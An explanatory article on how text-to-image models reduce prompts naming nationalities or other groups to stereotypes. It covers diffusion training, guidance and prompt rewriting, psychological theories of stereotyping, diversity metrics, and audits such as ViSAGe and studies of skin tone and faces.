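# Why text-to-image models reduce prompts that name a social group to a stereotype

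## From a prompt that names a group to a picture

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E, Google's Imagen and the downloadable Stable Diffusion. When the prompt names a social group, such as a nationality, an ethnicity or a disability, the pictures tend to look alike and to show whatever people most readily associate with that group. Journalists and researchers have documented this many times, but it is harder to determine where in the system the variety is lost.

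In 2023, reporters at the news site Rest of World gave Midjourney the prompt "an Indian person" 100 times. Ninety-nine of the pictures seemed to show a man, and almost all the subjects looked over 60, with wrinkles and gray or white hair. Ninety-two wore a turban or something similar. Most had prayer beads and a forehead mark associated with Hinduism, while Muslims, about 14% of India's population, were noticeably absent. Sangeeta Kamat, who has researched diversity in Indian higher education, thought many of the men resembled a sadhu, a kind of spiritual guru, but that their clothing was too elaborate for one. The prompt "a Mexican person" produced a sombrero or similar hat in 99 of 100 pictures. Every picture of "an American person" included a US flag, and no flags appeared in the pictures for the other nationalities.

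A group prompt, such as "an Indian person", names a social group. A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", asks for a person without naming a group. Models fail in different ways on the two kinds of prompt.

### What the model learns

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, gives the array's size as height × width × 3, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture 1,024 pixels on a side is therefore a list of about 3.1 million numbers. Almost every possible list of that length looks like static. A generative model learns which lists look like real pictures and roughly how common each sort of picture is, then produces new pictures.

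A text-to-image model learns from images paired with captions. LAION-5B, a public collection that developers have used for training, holds almost 6 billion such pairs from across the web. Web captions are often short or wrong, so some developers now use AI to write new ones. Microsoft trained its image model Lens on 800 million images with captions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that averaged about 109 words (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026, *Lens*).

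Training consists of spoiling pictures and teaching a network, the denoiser, to undo the damage. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, give the recipe for flow matching, a common current version of the method. Take a clean image x₀ and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and mix them:

x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

At σ = 0 the image is clean and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the value of σ and the caption, and predicts ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error, then repeats the process with another pair. In the first phase of Lens's training this happened about 1.2 billion times (400,000 rounds of 3,072 images).

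Generation reverses this process. The system starts from pure noise, gets a direction from the denoiser, takes a step toward a clean image, and repeats. Lens takes 20 steps by default.

The starting noise is random, and the same prompt with different noise gives a different picture. A prompt therefore defines a distribution over a vast range of possible pictures, some much more probable than others. Rest of World's hundred pictures of Indians were a hundred draws from one such distribution.

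*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that a perfect denoiser that takes enough steps would draw samples in the same proportions as its training data. If a third of the training pictures captioned "an Indian person" showed women, about a third of the generated ones would too. A count of 99 men in 100 puts the underlying share of men above roughly 94%, so luck can't explain it. Either the training pictures were already that lopsided, or something in the system made the generated pictures more lopsided than the training data.

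### The stages between prompt and picture

In many systems, a language model called a prompt rewriter expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. In an example from Abdulrahman and colleagues, the rewriter added bare branches, light snow, a pale gray sky and an explicit "no blossoms" to "a cherry tree in winter". Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users of commercial systems typically can't turn this step off, and that programmers can see the new text but people using the ordinary web page can't. So a user who doesn't mention clothes may still get a picture made from a prompt that specifies them.

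Next, the text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, one vector for each word or piece of a word. The denoiser never gets the words themselves, only these vectors, so anything it can do with the word "Indian" depends on how the encoder represents it. (At least two of the hundred "Indian" pictures had Native American-style feathered headdresses, so the word's other meaning was evidently getting through.)

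The denoiser then makes the picture, usually with classifier-free guidance. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty one, the null prompt, and guidance pushes the result toward the first and away from the second. The guidance scale, w, sets the strength of the push, and w = 1 means no extra push. Lens uses 5 by default. Ho and Salimans, who introduced the method and used a scale where 0 means no extra push, reported that guidance makes individual images better but the set of images less diverse. In most current systems, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

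Later tuning is last in this list, but it is finished before any user types a prompt. After the main training, developers adjust the denoiser to make pictures that score well with some judge, and often train a faster copy, a process called distillation. The *Lens* team did both. They used GPT-4.1-mini to score images against a checklist for each prompt, then distilled the model into a version that needs 4 steps and no guidance.

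Variety could disappear at any of these points, or be missing from the training data. Outsiders can't tell which happened with the Midjourney pictures. The company didn't answer Rest of World's questions about its training data. Open systems like Lens are more useful for finding the cause, because researchers can change one stage while keeping the others the same.

### Most frequent, average, most distinctive

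People often say that image models produce the "average" member of a group. "Average" can mean at least three things here, and clothing is a good example for distinguishing them.

Imagine a country where the most common outfit is a shirt and trousers, worn by 80% of adults, while the other 20% wear an ankle-length robe. In the rest of the world, 99% wear a shirt and trousers and 1% wear such a robe.

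The average, by contrast, is a garment that nobody in the country owns. If shirts end 70 cm below the shoulder and robes end 140 cm below it, the average garment ends at 84 cm, somewhere on the thigh.

The most distinctive type is the person in a robe. Robes are 20 times as common in this country as elsewhere. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which is how common a feature is in the group divided by how common it is in a comparison population. The ratio for shirts is about 0.8, so a shirt is, if anything, very slight evidence that someone comes from another country.

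The distribution of possible images for this country has two modes, which are regions where probability is concentrated. The larger mode is around shirts and the smaller one is around robes, with almost nothing at 84 cm in between. A working image model lands in one mode or the other, even though a network that minimizes squared error learns to predict an average. This is because the network averages only over the clean images that could plausibly lie behind the current noisy one, and every step rules out more of them. By the end, about one image is left, and it has either a shirt or a robe.

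Robes are a minority among the country's people, so a hundred pictures that all show robes represent neither the average person there nor the most common type. But robes could be a majority among pictures whose captions name the country, if people don't bother to mention the country when the subject is wearing a shirt. Rest of World attributed the sameness of its images to systems that discard outliers and stay close to dominant trends. That explains the turbans only if they were already dominant in the pictures from which Midjourney learned what "an Indian person" looks like. They may have been, but that would still leave open why pictures with such captions mostly showed turbans.

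### Three effects that get run together

The word "bias" in this field covers several complaints. Three of them matter here.

A neutral prompt names a profession but no social group. The group shares are the proportions of men, women, ethnic groups and so on among the people in the resulting images, and they can be badly skewed. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) includes a batch of 16 images that the model FLUX.1-dev made for "bookkeeper". An automatic classifier labeled 12 of the people White and 4 Latino, and 13 female and 3 male. The batch illustrates the kind of thing people count, but 16 images are too few to measure the shares reliably.

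Images made from the same group prompt can differ too little from each other, a problem called low within-group diversity. Crimmins reported in the Daily Dot that a disability advocate generated "an autistic person" 148 times and got white men in all but two images. That informal test had no control, but in 2025 *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, by Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues, compared matching prompts with and without autism across several models. The autistic people in the images were strikingly uniform in skin color, gender and age, while the others were more varied.

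A picture can also be a caricature, which exaggerates the features that set a group apart. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing everyday things like cooking and jogging. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the images. No one has a worldwide figure for how many people cook or jog in traditional dress, so that number alone doesn't prove exaggeration. Stronger evidence is that 15.9% of the jogging and soccer images showed people in clothes that were impractical for the sport.

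These three need different measurements. Measuring group shares requires a count and a baseline to compare it with. Measuring within-group diversity only requires comparing several images from the same prompt with each other. Identifying caricature requires knowing something about the real group. Alsudais made one image per model for each nationality and activity. That is a reasonable way to look for caricature across 206 nationalities, but it can't measure how much repeated images of Moroccans jogging, for example, would differ.

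Each effect can also occur without the other two. The table uses the imaginary country again, with the added assumption that half of all doctors are women.

| What the model does | 100 images of "a doctor" | 100 images of "a person from the country" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches reality | 50 women, 50 men | 80 shirts, 20 robes; all sorts of people |
| Skewed group shares only | 10 women, 90 men | 80 shirts, 20 robes; all sorts of people |
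| Low within-group diversity only | 50 women, 50 men | 100 shirts, all on nearly the same middle-aged man |
| Caricature only | 50 women, 50 men | 50 shirts, 50 robes; all sorts of people |

In the last row, robes appear two and a half times as often as they should, so the pictures exaggerate what is distinctive about the country. Yet the clothing has also become more varied. The chance that two randomly chosen pictures differ in dress has risen from 32% to 50%. A test that measured only variety would score this as an improvement.

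Urman and colleagues draw the lines differently. They define "flattening" as a narrow representation of a culture and treat stereotyping as a subtype of it, so on their definition nothing can be stereotyped without also being narrow. This suits their study of rewriters that insert the same few words into prompts on unrelated topics, but it would miss the case in the bottom row of the table.

Real models also provide some evidence that accurate group shares and variety don't always go together. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 prompts built from occupations, places and surnames, with 100 images for each prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo strayed furthest overall from US census figures on race but produced the widest range of skin tones. Imagen 4 Fast produced lighter and more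 uniform skin tones. The prompts didn't name a race, so these results show variety across a model's output in general and only hint at what happens within a named group.

The Midjourney pictures show both low diversity and caricature, but not always in the same features. Indians are about as likely to be male as anyone else, so the 99 men reflect a loss of variety rather than an exaggeration of anything Indian. The turbans show both problems, because real Indian dress is far more varied and a turban is something outsiders would recognize as Indian.

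## How a stereotype differs from an average

Most Indians don't wear turbans, but a turban is a fairly good clue that a man is Indian. Research on human stereotypes suggests that people also tend to picture groups by such clues. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a formula in *Stereotypes*. They built on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who thought a feature seems typical of a class when it is much more frequent there than in a comparison class. Such a feature has a high likelihood ratio, Pr(t|G)/Pr(t|−G), where G is the group, −G is the comparison group and t is a type of person, such as someone with red hair.

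Bordalo and colleagues call such types "representative", but "distinctive" is clearer, because a representative sample of the group might contain very few of them.

### The Florida example

Many Americans think of Floridians as old. In the 2010 census figures that Bordalo and colleagues use, 17.4% of Florida residents were 65 or over, against 13.1% of all Americans. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33, the highest of any age band. The most common band in Florida was 20 to 44, with 31.7% of residents, but its ratio is below 1 because its share of the national population was slightly larger. Anyone who guesses that a Floridian is 65 or over will be wrong about five times in six.

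The proposed explanation for this thinking is that people replace a hard question, how hair color is distributed among the Irish, with an easier one, which hair color sets the Irish apart. The answer to the easier question is red, although only about 10% of Irish people have red hair. This is different from confusing the probability that an Irish person has red hair with the probability that a red-haired person is Irish. The second probability is tiny because few people in the world are Irish, so that mistake would make people underestimate how common red hair is in Ireland.

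In the formula, a person has the true shares stored in memory but recalls a distorted version:

Pr_st(t|G) = Pr(t|G)·h(t) / Σ_s Pr(s|G)·h(s)

Here h(t) is a weight that rises with the likelihood ratio of type t and falls as the ratios of the other types rise. The denominator makes the shares add up to 1.

Bordalo and colleagues (2016) offer three versions of the weight. With truncation, a person remembers only the d most distinctive types, in their true proportions to one another. With rank-based discounting, each step down the ranking multiplies the weight by a constant δ between 0 and 1. The third version is a power of the likelihood ratio, h(t) = [Pr(t|G)/Pr(t|−G)]^θ, where θ = 0 means no distortion and larger values mean more. This version matters for image models because the formula for classifier-free guidance has a similar form.

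The table applies each version to Florida. The values of θ, δ and d are only illustrations.

| Age | Florida | US | Likelihood ratio | Power, θ = 1 | Rank discount, δ = 0.5 | Truncation, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 18.9% | 0% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 32.3% | 60.8% |
| 65+ | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 41.6% | 39.2% |

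The choice of weight determines which age group is largest. With the power version, young adults remain the largest group at θ = 1, and the over-65s become the largest, at 29%, when θ is raised to 2. Truncation removes everyone under 45, but the middle-aged still outnumber the over-65s.

### A kernel of truth

Florida's population is older than the rest of the country's, so the stereotype is right about the direction of the difference but wrong about its size. Psychologists call this the kernel-of-truth hypothesis, and Bordalo and colleagues cite Judd and Park's 1993 version, in which stereotypes are based on some empirical reality but may exaggerate it. When the likelihood ratio rises steadily along a scale such as age or income, the formula likewise predicts that people will overestimate the average of the higher group and underestimate that of the lower one.

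Exaggeration can also make a group look more varied than it is, as with the 50 robes in the imaginary country. If a group has more people at both extremes than its comparison group, the formula inflates both extremes without changing the average. For example, people may imagine immigrants to the United States as either unskilled or very skilled.

The stereotype also depends on the comparison group. The Irish stand out for red hair when compared with Europeans in general, but they are more likely to stand out as Catholic when compared with the Scots. Bordalo and colleagues show in their appendix that with only two groups, the most distinctive type for one is the least distinctive for the other. A prompt like "an Indian person" doesn't name a comparison group, so anyone who applies this theory to image models has to say what takes its place.

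According to the paper, distortion is worst when groups are similar, meaning that the same types are common in both. Blond hair is distinctive of Swedes and also their most common hair color, so the stereotype is a decent guide. But when two groups share a most common type, it can't be the most distinctive type for both, so at least one group gets a stereotype based on something less common. The imaginary country fits this case, since shirts are the usual outfit both there and abroad. With θ = 1, the power version raises its share of robe wearers from 20% to 86%, but raises Florida's share of over-65s only from 17% to 23%, because the likelihood ratio for robes is much higher, at 20. If two groups were almost identical, every ratio would be close to 1 and the power version would barely distort anything, whereas truncation to a single type would distort the picture completely. The claim about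 similar groups therefore needs some care, and a rare feature that is far rarer elsewhere is the more worrying case.

### Tests with T-shirts and voters

To test whether the comparison group changes beliefs, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix. For the others, 13 boys wore purple and 12 wore blue, so only girls wore green. (The colors swapped roles between participants.) After some filler questions, participants said which color was most common in each group, with an incentive to be accurate.

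When the two groups matched, 35% of people wrongly picked the less common color, compared with 46% when that color was unique to the group. The girls were the same in both cases, so the comparison must have caused the shift. The shift was modest, given that nobody in the other group wore the color and the two colors were almost tied to begin with. Across several variants with more than 1,000 people in total, the effect went in the predicted direction in eight of 11 samples.

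Their second test used two surveys of American political opinion. In one, liberals and conservatives gave their own views on 45 moral questions and guessed the views of a "typical" liberal or conservative. In the other, a long-running election survey, people said where the two parties stood. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between the sides, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales. Distinctiveness helped predict the size of the error. When asked how much it matters morally whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, conservatives averaged 4.21 out of 6, but people guessed 3.15. On that question, the most distinctive conservative answers were far from the most common one. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive answer was also the most common, and the guesses were off by only 0.09.

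The survey evidence is weaker on causes because the researchers could not change the comparison group. The positions people assigned to the parties are also only a stand-in for their beliefs about liberals and conservatives. The surveys suggest that human stereotypes are fairly mild, since truncation fitted the beliefs best when it was assumed that people kept four or five of the six or seven possible answers and forgot only the least distinctive ones.

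Almost all of Midjourney's images of Mexicans include sombreros, which is much more extreme than that. But a belief about how many Mexicans wear sombreros differs from a drawing of one Mexican. If a hundred people each had to draw a Mexican, nearly all of them might include a sombrero, even if none believed that most Mexicans wear one.

### How accurate are stereotypes?

*Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 2015) called stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology". An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, put the number of studies at over 50 and noted, for comparison, that fewer than 5% of effects in the field exceed a correlation of 0.50. *Unasked Questions* (Jussim, 2018) repeated the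 claim but granted that not all stereotypes are accurate. In 2004, the psychologist David Schneider conceded only that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate" (quoted by Bordalo and colleagues).

Part of the disagreement is about what "accurate" means. A correlation measures whether people get the order and relative spacing of groups right. Suppose the true shares of over-65s in three states are 13%, 15% and 17%, and someone guesses 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every gap is five times its true size. Similarly, on the moral questions in the political data, the two sides' true averages account for 83% of the variation in beliefs about conservatives and 92% in beliefs about liberals, even though people exaggerated nearly every gap.

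The accuracy of stereotypes also varies by subject. According to Bordalo and colleagues, many studies of race and gender find that people's beliefs are roughly accurate, while others find that people overstate or understate the differences between groups. The evidence of exaggeration is clearer for age and politics.

Jussim and colleagues can be right about the accuracy of stereotypes even if image models misrepresent groups. A model that put sombreros on 99% of Mexicans and 1% of Swedes would correctly show that Mexicans wear them more often, but it would greatly exaggerate how many Mexicans do.

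### Warmth and competence

The likelihood ratio identifies the most distinctive type in a list, but it doesn't determine which types are on the list. They could be hair colors, religions or ages, and Bordalo and colleagues don't try to explain which of these comes to mind. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) addresses that question with the Stereotype Content Model. According to the model, people mainly want to know whether another group means well (warmth) and whether it can carry out its intentions (competence). The two dimensions give four combinations, each with its own emotion. The examples in the table come from the paper and describe how American society saw these groups, not what the groups were actually like.

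| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity: elderly people, disabled people, housewives | Admiration: one's own group, close allies |
| **Low warmth** | Contempt: welfare recipients, poor people | Envy: Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists |

The model also predicts that people will tend to see high-status groups as competent and groups they compete with as cold. Fiske and colleagues found this pattern in American samples, and *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* reports it among Chinese students, with correlations of 0.81 between status and competence and −0.77 between competition and warmth.

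A group's name can cover more than one stereotype. In early studies by Fiske and colleagues, respondents rated "Blacks" in the middle on both warmth and competence. The researchers suspected that respondents were averaging two different images, so they next asked about Black professionals and poor Black people separately. If they were right, the middle ratings matched nobody's actual stereotype. "Disabled people" is also too broad a label. *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* cites research in which people with physical disabilities are seen as warm but incompetent, and people with mental illness as cold and incompetent.

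The stereotype content model might help predict facial expressions in pictures, such as a kindly smile on an old woman or a hard stare on a rich man. It can't predict items such as a sombrero, because two groups with identical scores for warmth and competence can have stereotypes that look completely different.

Later work found that the two dimensions, warmth and competence, leave out much of the content of stereotypes. In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked 400 Americans to write down whatever characteristics came to mind for groups such as vegans, CEOs and undocumented immigrants. Morality, which counts as part of warmth, was the most common topic, at 18.5% of answers. But 7% of answers were about appearance, 4.8% about health and 1.2% about geography, none of which the original model covers. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language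 Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) ran a similar test on three language models. Warmth and competence covered only about 54% to 63% of the answers, and appearance made up 6% to 8%.

Even these figures probably understate how much looks matter. The human participants had to answer in one or two words, which suits "greedy" better than "in a long embroidered robe". The examples under appearance are also mostly about bodies, like "fat" and "attractive". Someone listing traits can leave out clothes, but an image model has to show the person wearing something and place them somewhere.

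Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* that evaluations of AI usually ignore who holds a stereotype and where. People in different regions know different stereotypes about the same group. The paper also warns that a lopsided association isn't necessarily a stereotype. For example, it is accurate to show the French kings of the 1600s as white.

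### Measuring caricature in text

Some researchers use language models to imitate survey respondents, and worry that the imitations are caricatures. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure caricature. Under its definition, a caricature sets its subject apart from others, which the paper calls individuation, and exaggerates the features that do so. Individuation alone is harmless, since groups do differ on some topics. A portrayal so distorted that nobody could recognize the subject isn't a caricature.

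The study had GPT-4 write online comments and interview answers as various kinds of people, with 100 texts for each combination of person and topic. It measured individuation by training a classifier to distinguish, for example, a nonbinary person's comments on computers from those of an unspecified "person". If the classifier does no better than chance, the comments can't be a caricature.

To measure exaggeration, they made a scale that runs from comments on computers by an unspecified person, at 0, to comments by a nonbinary person with no topic given, at 1. The program finds the words that distinguish these two sets, converts them into numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how far the nonbinary person's comments on computers lean toward the second set. A high score means that the comments reflect the person's identity more than the topic. In one example, the "person" wrote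 about computers while the "nonbinary person" wrote mostly about identity.

Individuation was too easy to be very useful, because the classifier was more than 95% accurate for every kind of person in the interviews. The exaggeration scores varied more. In the online comments, they were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones.

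The comments by "a woman" scored low, yet they contained many stereotypes. When given no topic, GPT-4 had the woman praise her new vacuum cleaner. The method uses that text as its reference for how a woman sounds, and the calculation includes no data from real women. It can therefore detect when a group's name dominates a text, but not whether the model's underlying depiction of the group is fair.

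The same approach could work for images, by comparing those generated from "a Mexican person using a computer" with those from "a person using a computer" and from "a Mexican person". Showing the person at the computer in a sombrero would raise the score.

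## What audits of group prompts have found

Most audits of image models measure how often groups appear, not how people within a group are depicted. According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, automated audits typically label the gender and race of the people in the images, then check whether the categories appear equally often or match occupation statistics. A model could pass this test even if every Black woman it drew looked the same. Measuring within-group diversity or caricature requires other tools, each of which can give misleading results.

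### Measuring how alike images are

Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't work, because shifting a face slightly to one side changes nearly every pixel. Researchers instead use a network that converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for images that look similar. CLIP, a popular network trained on images and their captions, responds to the whole picture, including its style and composition. Face-recognition networks respond only to the face. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of n images from one group prompt, each scaled to length 1, then

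mean pairwise similarity = Σ_{i≠j} eᵢ·eⱼ / [n(n − 1)]

The higher this is, the less varied the images are.

Mucher and colleagues use a variant called the homogeneity gap, which is the mean similarity among images within a group minus the mean similarity between groups. The gap is useful because it stays about the same when a model puts everyone in front of the same gray wall, which raises both figures. But it mixes low diversity with distinctiveness. Suppose groups A and B both have a within-group similarity of 0.5, while A's similarity to everyone else is 0.4 and B's is 0.3. B's gap is twice as large (0.2 against 0.1) because its members look less like other people, even though they are no more alike than A's. A caricature could therefore raise the gap without making the pictures any more uniform.

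The Vendi score estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, calculate it by putting the similarity of every pair of images into an n × n table, dividing by n, and finding the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n, the number of images, if they have nothing in common. Photos of people have a lot in common, so their scores are low in practice. A set of 20 images scores about 2.8 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, and about 1.8 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9.

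Like any measure of variety, the Vendi score can be higher for a caricature than for an accurate set of images. In the imaginary country where people wear shirts or robes, if all shirt pictures are identical, all robe pictures are identical, and the two kinds share nothing, the accurate 80/20 mix scores 1.65 and the exaggerated 50/50 mix scores 2.

Skin tone is easier to interpret. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) used software to find the skin in each image and convert its color into a system that matches human vision. The difference between two colors, ΔE, runs from 0 for identical colors to 100 for opposites such as black and white. On faces, a ΔE of 5 or less is hard to see. The spread is the average difference between each image's skin tone and the typical skin tone for the prompt. Lighting can distort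 it, and it doesn't measure clothes, age or setting, so a hundred images of old men in turbans could still have a high spread if their skin tones varied.

None of these measures detects whether a hat is a sombrero. People or another AI model have to identify such details by labeling the picture, usually from a list of known stereotypes. Labeling from a list will miss any stereotype that isn't on it.

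### When the network sees some groups as more alike

A more serious problem with embeddings is that the network that produces them may represent some groups as more alike than others, even in photographs of real people.

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, measured how often face recognition systems wrongly matched two different people of the same race and gender as the same person. The test used about 65,000 photographs of adults from FairFace, a collection of real faces. With a commercial system used in forensic work, the rate was 2.5 times the median group's rate for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, about equal to it for Black and Middle Eastern faces, and 0.3 times for White faces. Seven open-source systems had smaller differences, but their highest group still had about three times the rate of their lowest.

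So if an image model produced perfectly realistic Indian and White faces, a test based on one of these systems could still rate the Indian faces as too uniform. This concern applies to Mucher and colleagues, who used one of the seven to compare faces. A fair test has to run real photographs through the same network and measure how much *more* alike the generated faces are.

Geradts tested only face-recognition systems, so any such bias in CLIP would have to be measured separately. Early versions of Stable Diffusion also use CLIP as their text encoder, so if CLIP doesn't distinguish well between members of some group, this could affect both the pictures and the score.

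### Stereotypes of 135 nationalities

Researchers documented stereotyped images before they had good ways to measure them. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues published *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, an influential study of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It mostly examined what the model added when a prompt named no group, such as brown skin and a beard for "terrorist". But *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) also credits it with finding that explicitly asking for the opposite of a stereotype had limited effect. Also in 2023, Qadri and colleagues worked with communities in South Asia and described an "outsider's gaze" in the images.

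Both studies covered only a few groups, whereas *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) covered 135 nationalities, and its results remain the baseline for work on group prompts. The researchers started with an existing database of national stereotypes containing 1,994 attributes. Many of these, like "talkative", are hard to draw, so three annotators rated each one, and the researchers kept the 385 that all three thought an image could show, such as a sombrero.

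Stable Diffusion 1.4 then made 15 images for each nationality, five from each of three prompts ("a photo of a Mexican person", "a portrait of a Mexican person" and "a Mexican person"). Annotators who didn't know which nationality the prompt had named marked the attributes they could see in each image. Their options were the nationality's stereotyped attributes and an equal number of random visual attributes that weren't on its list. They judged 40,057 pairs of images and attributes.

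For each nationality, Jha and colleagues calculated

stereotypical tendency = share of stereotyped attributes marked / share of random attributes marked

On average, annotators were three times as likely to mark a stereotyped attribute as a random one. For Nigerians, the ratio was 27. For some nationalities, including Swedes and Togolese, it was infinite because annotators marked no random attributes. The figures for single countries call for caution because they depend on 15 images and sometimes very short lists of stereotypes. The database had 63 visual stereotypes for Australians but just one for each of about 30 nationalities, which the researchers left out of this part of the analysis.

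The threefold average shows that the pictures contain known stereotypes, but not that they exaggerate them. Real photographs would probably score above 1 too, since Mexicans presumably wear sombreros more often than kilts. The list for Indians includes "brown", which accurately describes many Indians. The likelihood ratio compares how common one feature is in two populations, whereas both numbers in this ratio come from pictures of the same nationality. To measure exaggeration, Jha and colleagues would have needed annotators to label a representative set of real photographs in the same way.

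They also tried replacing the annotators with an automatic captioning system. Only about 45% of the stereotypes it picked out matched ones that annotators often marked. For Indians, it came up with cows and elephants, which weren't necessarily in the images.

### Asking for something else

The second half of *ViSAGe* is about what Jha and colleagues call "stereotypical pull". They define it as a model's tendency to produce stereotyped images of a group when the prompt only names the group, and even when it explicitly asks for something non-stereotypical.

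One audit used CLIP to measure the similarity between three sets of images for each nationality: a default set ("a Bangladeshi person"), a stereotyped set ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and a non-stereotyped set ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were closer to the stereotyped images than to the non-stereotyped ones. If the stereotypes made no difference, this would be expected for about half of the nationalities (67 or 68).

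Accurate pictures could also produce some of this. If the stereotype is that Swedes are blond, an ordinary picture of a Swede should look more like "a blond Swedish person" than like a Swede with a randomly chosen feature. The count of 121 also doesn't measure how large the differences were.

The model's images of a rich Bangladeshi looked much like its images of a poor one, and both looked like the images it made with no adjective. For Swiss people, who are stereotyped as wealthy, it made clearly different images for "rich", "poor" and no adjective. Similarly, images of Australians changed visibly when the prompt specified a body size, while images of Ethiopians barely changed. Across the study, the images for stereotyped and non-stereotyped prompts were especially similar for nationalities from the Global South. A rich Bangladeshi can look rich, so accuracy doesn't excuse this result. The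 images seem to have depended on the nationality and very little on the adjective.

Wodziński and colleagues found something similar with autism. The most frequent symbol in their images was a puzzle piece, which many autistic people dislike because it suggests that something is missing. When they asked for a picture of autism without a puzzle theme, every model except DeepSeek's Janus-Pro still included one. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping, because the prompt itself contained the word "puzzle" and the models may have handled "without" badly.

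### Faces and skin tones

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) looked for racial groups whose generated faces were too similar. The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of six races with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a 2023 model, and compared the faces using a network trained on photographs of celebrities. White faces were the most varied and Middle Eastern faces the least, with a mean similarity of 0.61 among the Middle Eastern faces. In a small sample the researchers examined by eye, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and all the women seemed to be wearing traditional clothes.

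They had no real photographs for comparison, so some of the difference could come from the network. Geradts's results suggest that the network is likely to make White faces look more varied than others, but not that Middle Eastern faces should come last, since the commercial system confused real Middle Eastern people at only about the median rate. After AlDahoul and colleagues retrained the model on more varied faces, the figure for Middle Eastern people fell to 0.41, so the network can tell these faces apart when they differ.

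Pictures like these may also affect what people believe. AlDahoul and colleagues showed some American participants six images of bearded Middle Eastern men, then asked what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Their estimates were less accurate than those of people who saw no images, while images with varied facial hair made estimates more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues examined skin tones in images of people with 93 stigmatized identities, including ethnic groups and people with psoriasis or a criminal record. They made 50 images per prompt with three versions of Stable Diffusion. The table shows the average spread in skin tone, measured as ΔE.

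| Prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person", no identity given | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| Ethnic groups | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| Disabilities | 7.97 | 7.73 | 4.09 |
| All stigmatized identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |

The biggest difference by far was between model versions. SDXL produced much more uniform skin tones than its predecessors for every group, and also for the baseline prompt, "a person", which states no identity. Wilson and colleagues emphasize that about 65% of SDXL's images of stigmatized people showed less variety in skin tone than its baseline images. But the averages are close, and the baseline rests on a single prompt with 50 images. They also conclude that Stable Diffusion makes racial and ethnic groups more uniform than other people. That holds for version 1.5, but in SDXL the ethnic groups were slightly more varied than the baseline.

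A result about Black people looks more like caricature. Their average skin tone, already the darkest of any group, fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in SDXL on a lightness scale from 0 to 100, while the average across all the identities changed little (59.6 to 57.5). No one compared either figure with a representative sample of Black people, so it is hard to say which version was closer to reality, but exaggeration would produce this kind of shift toward a group's most distinctive feature.

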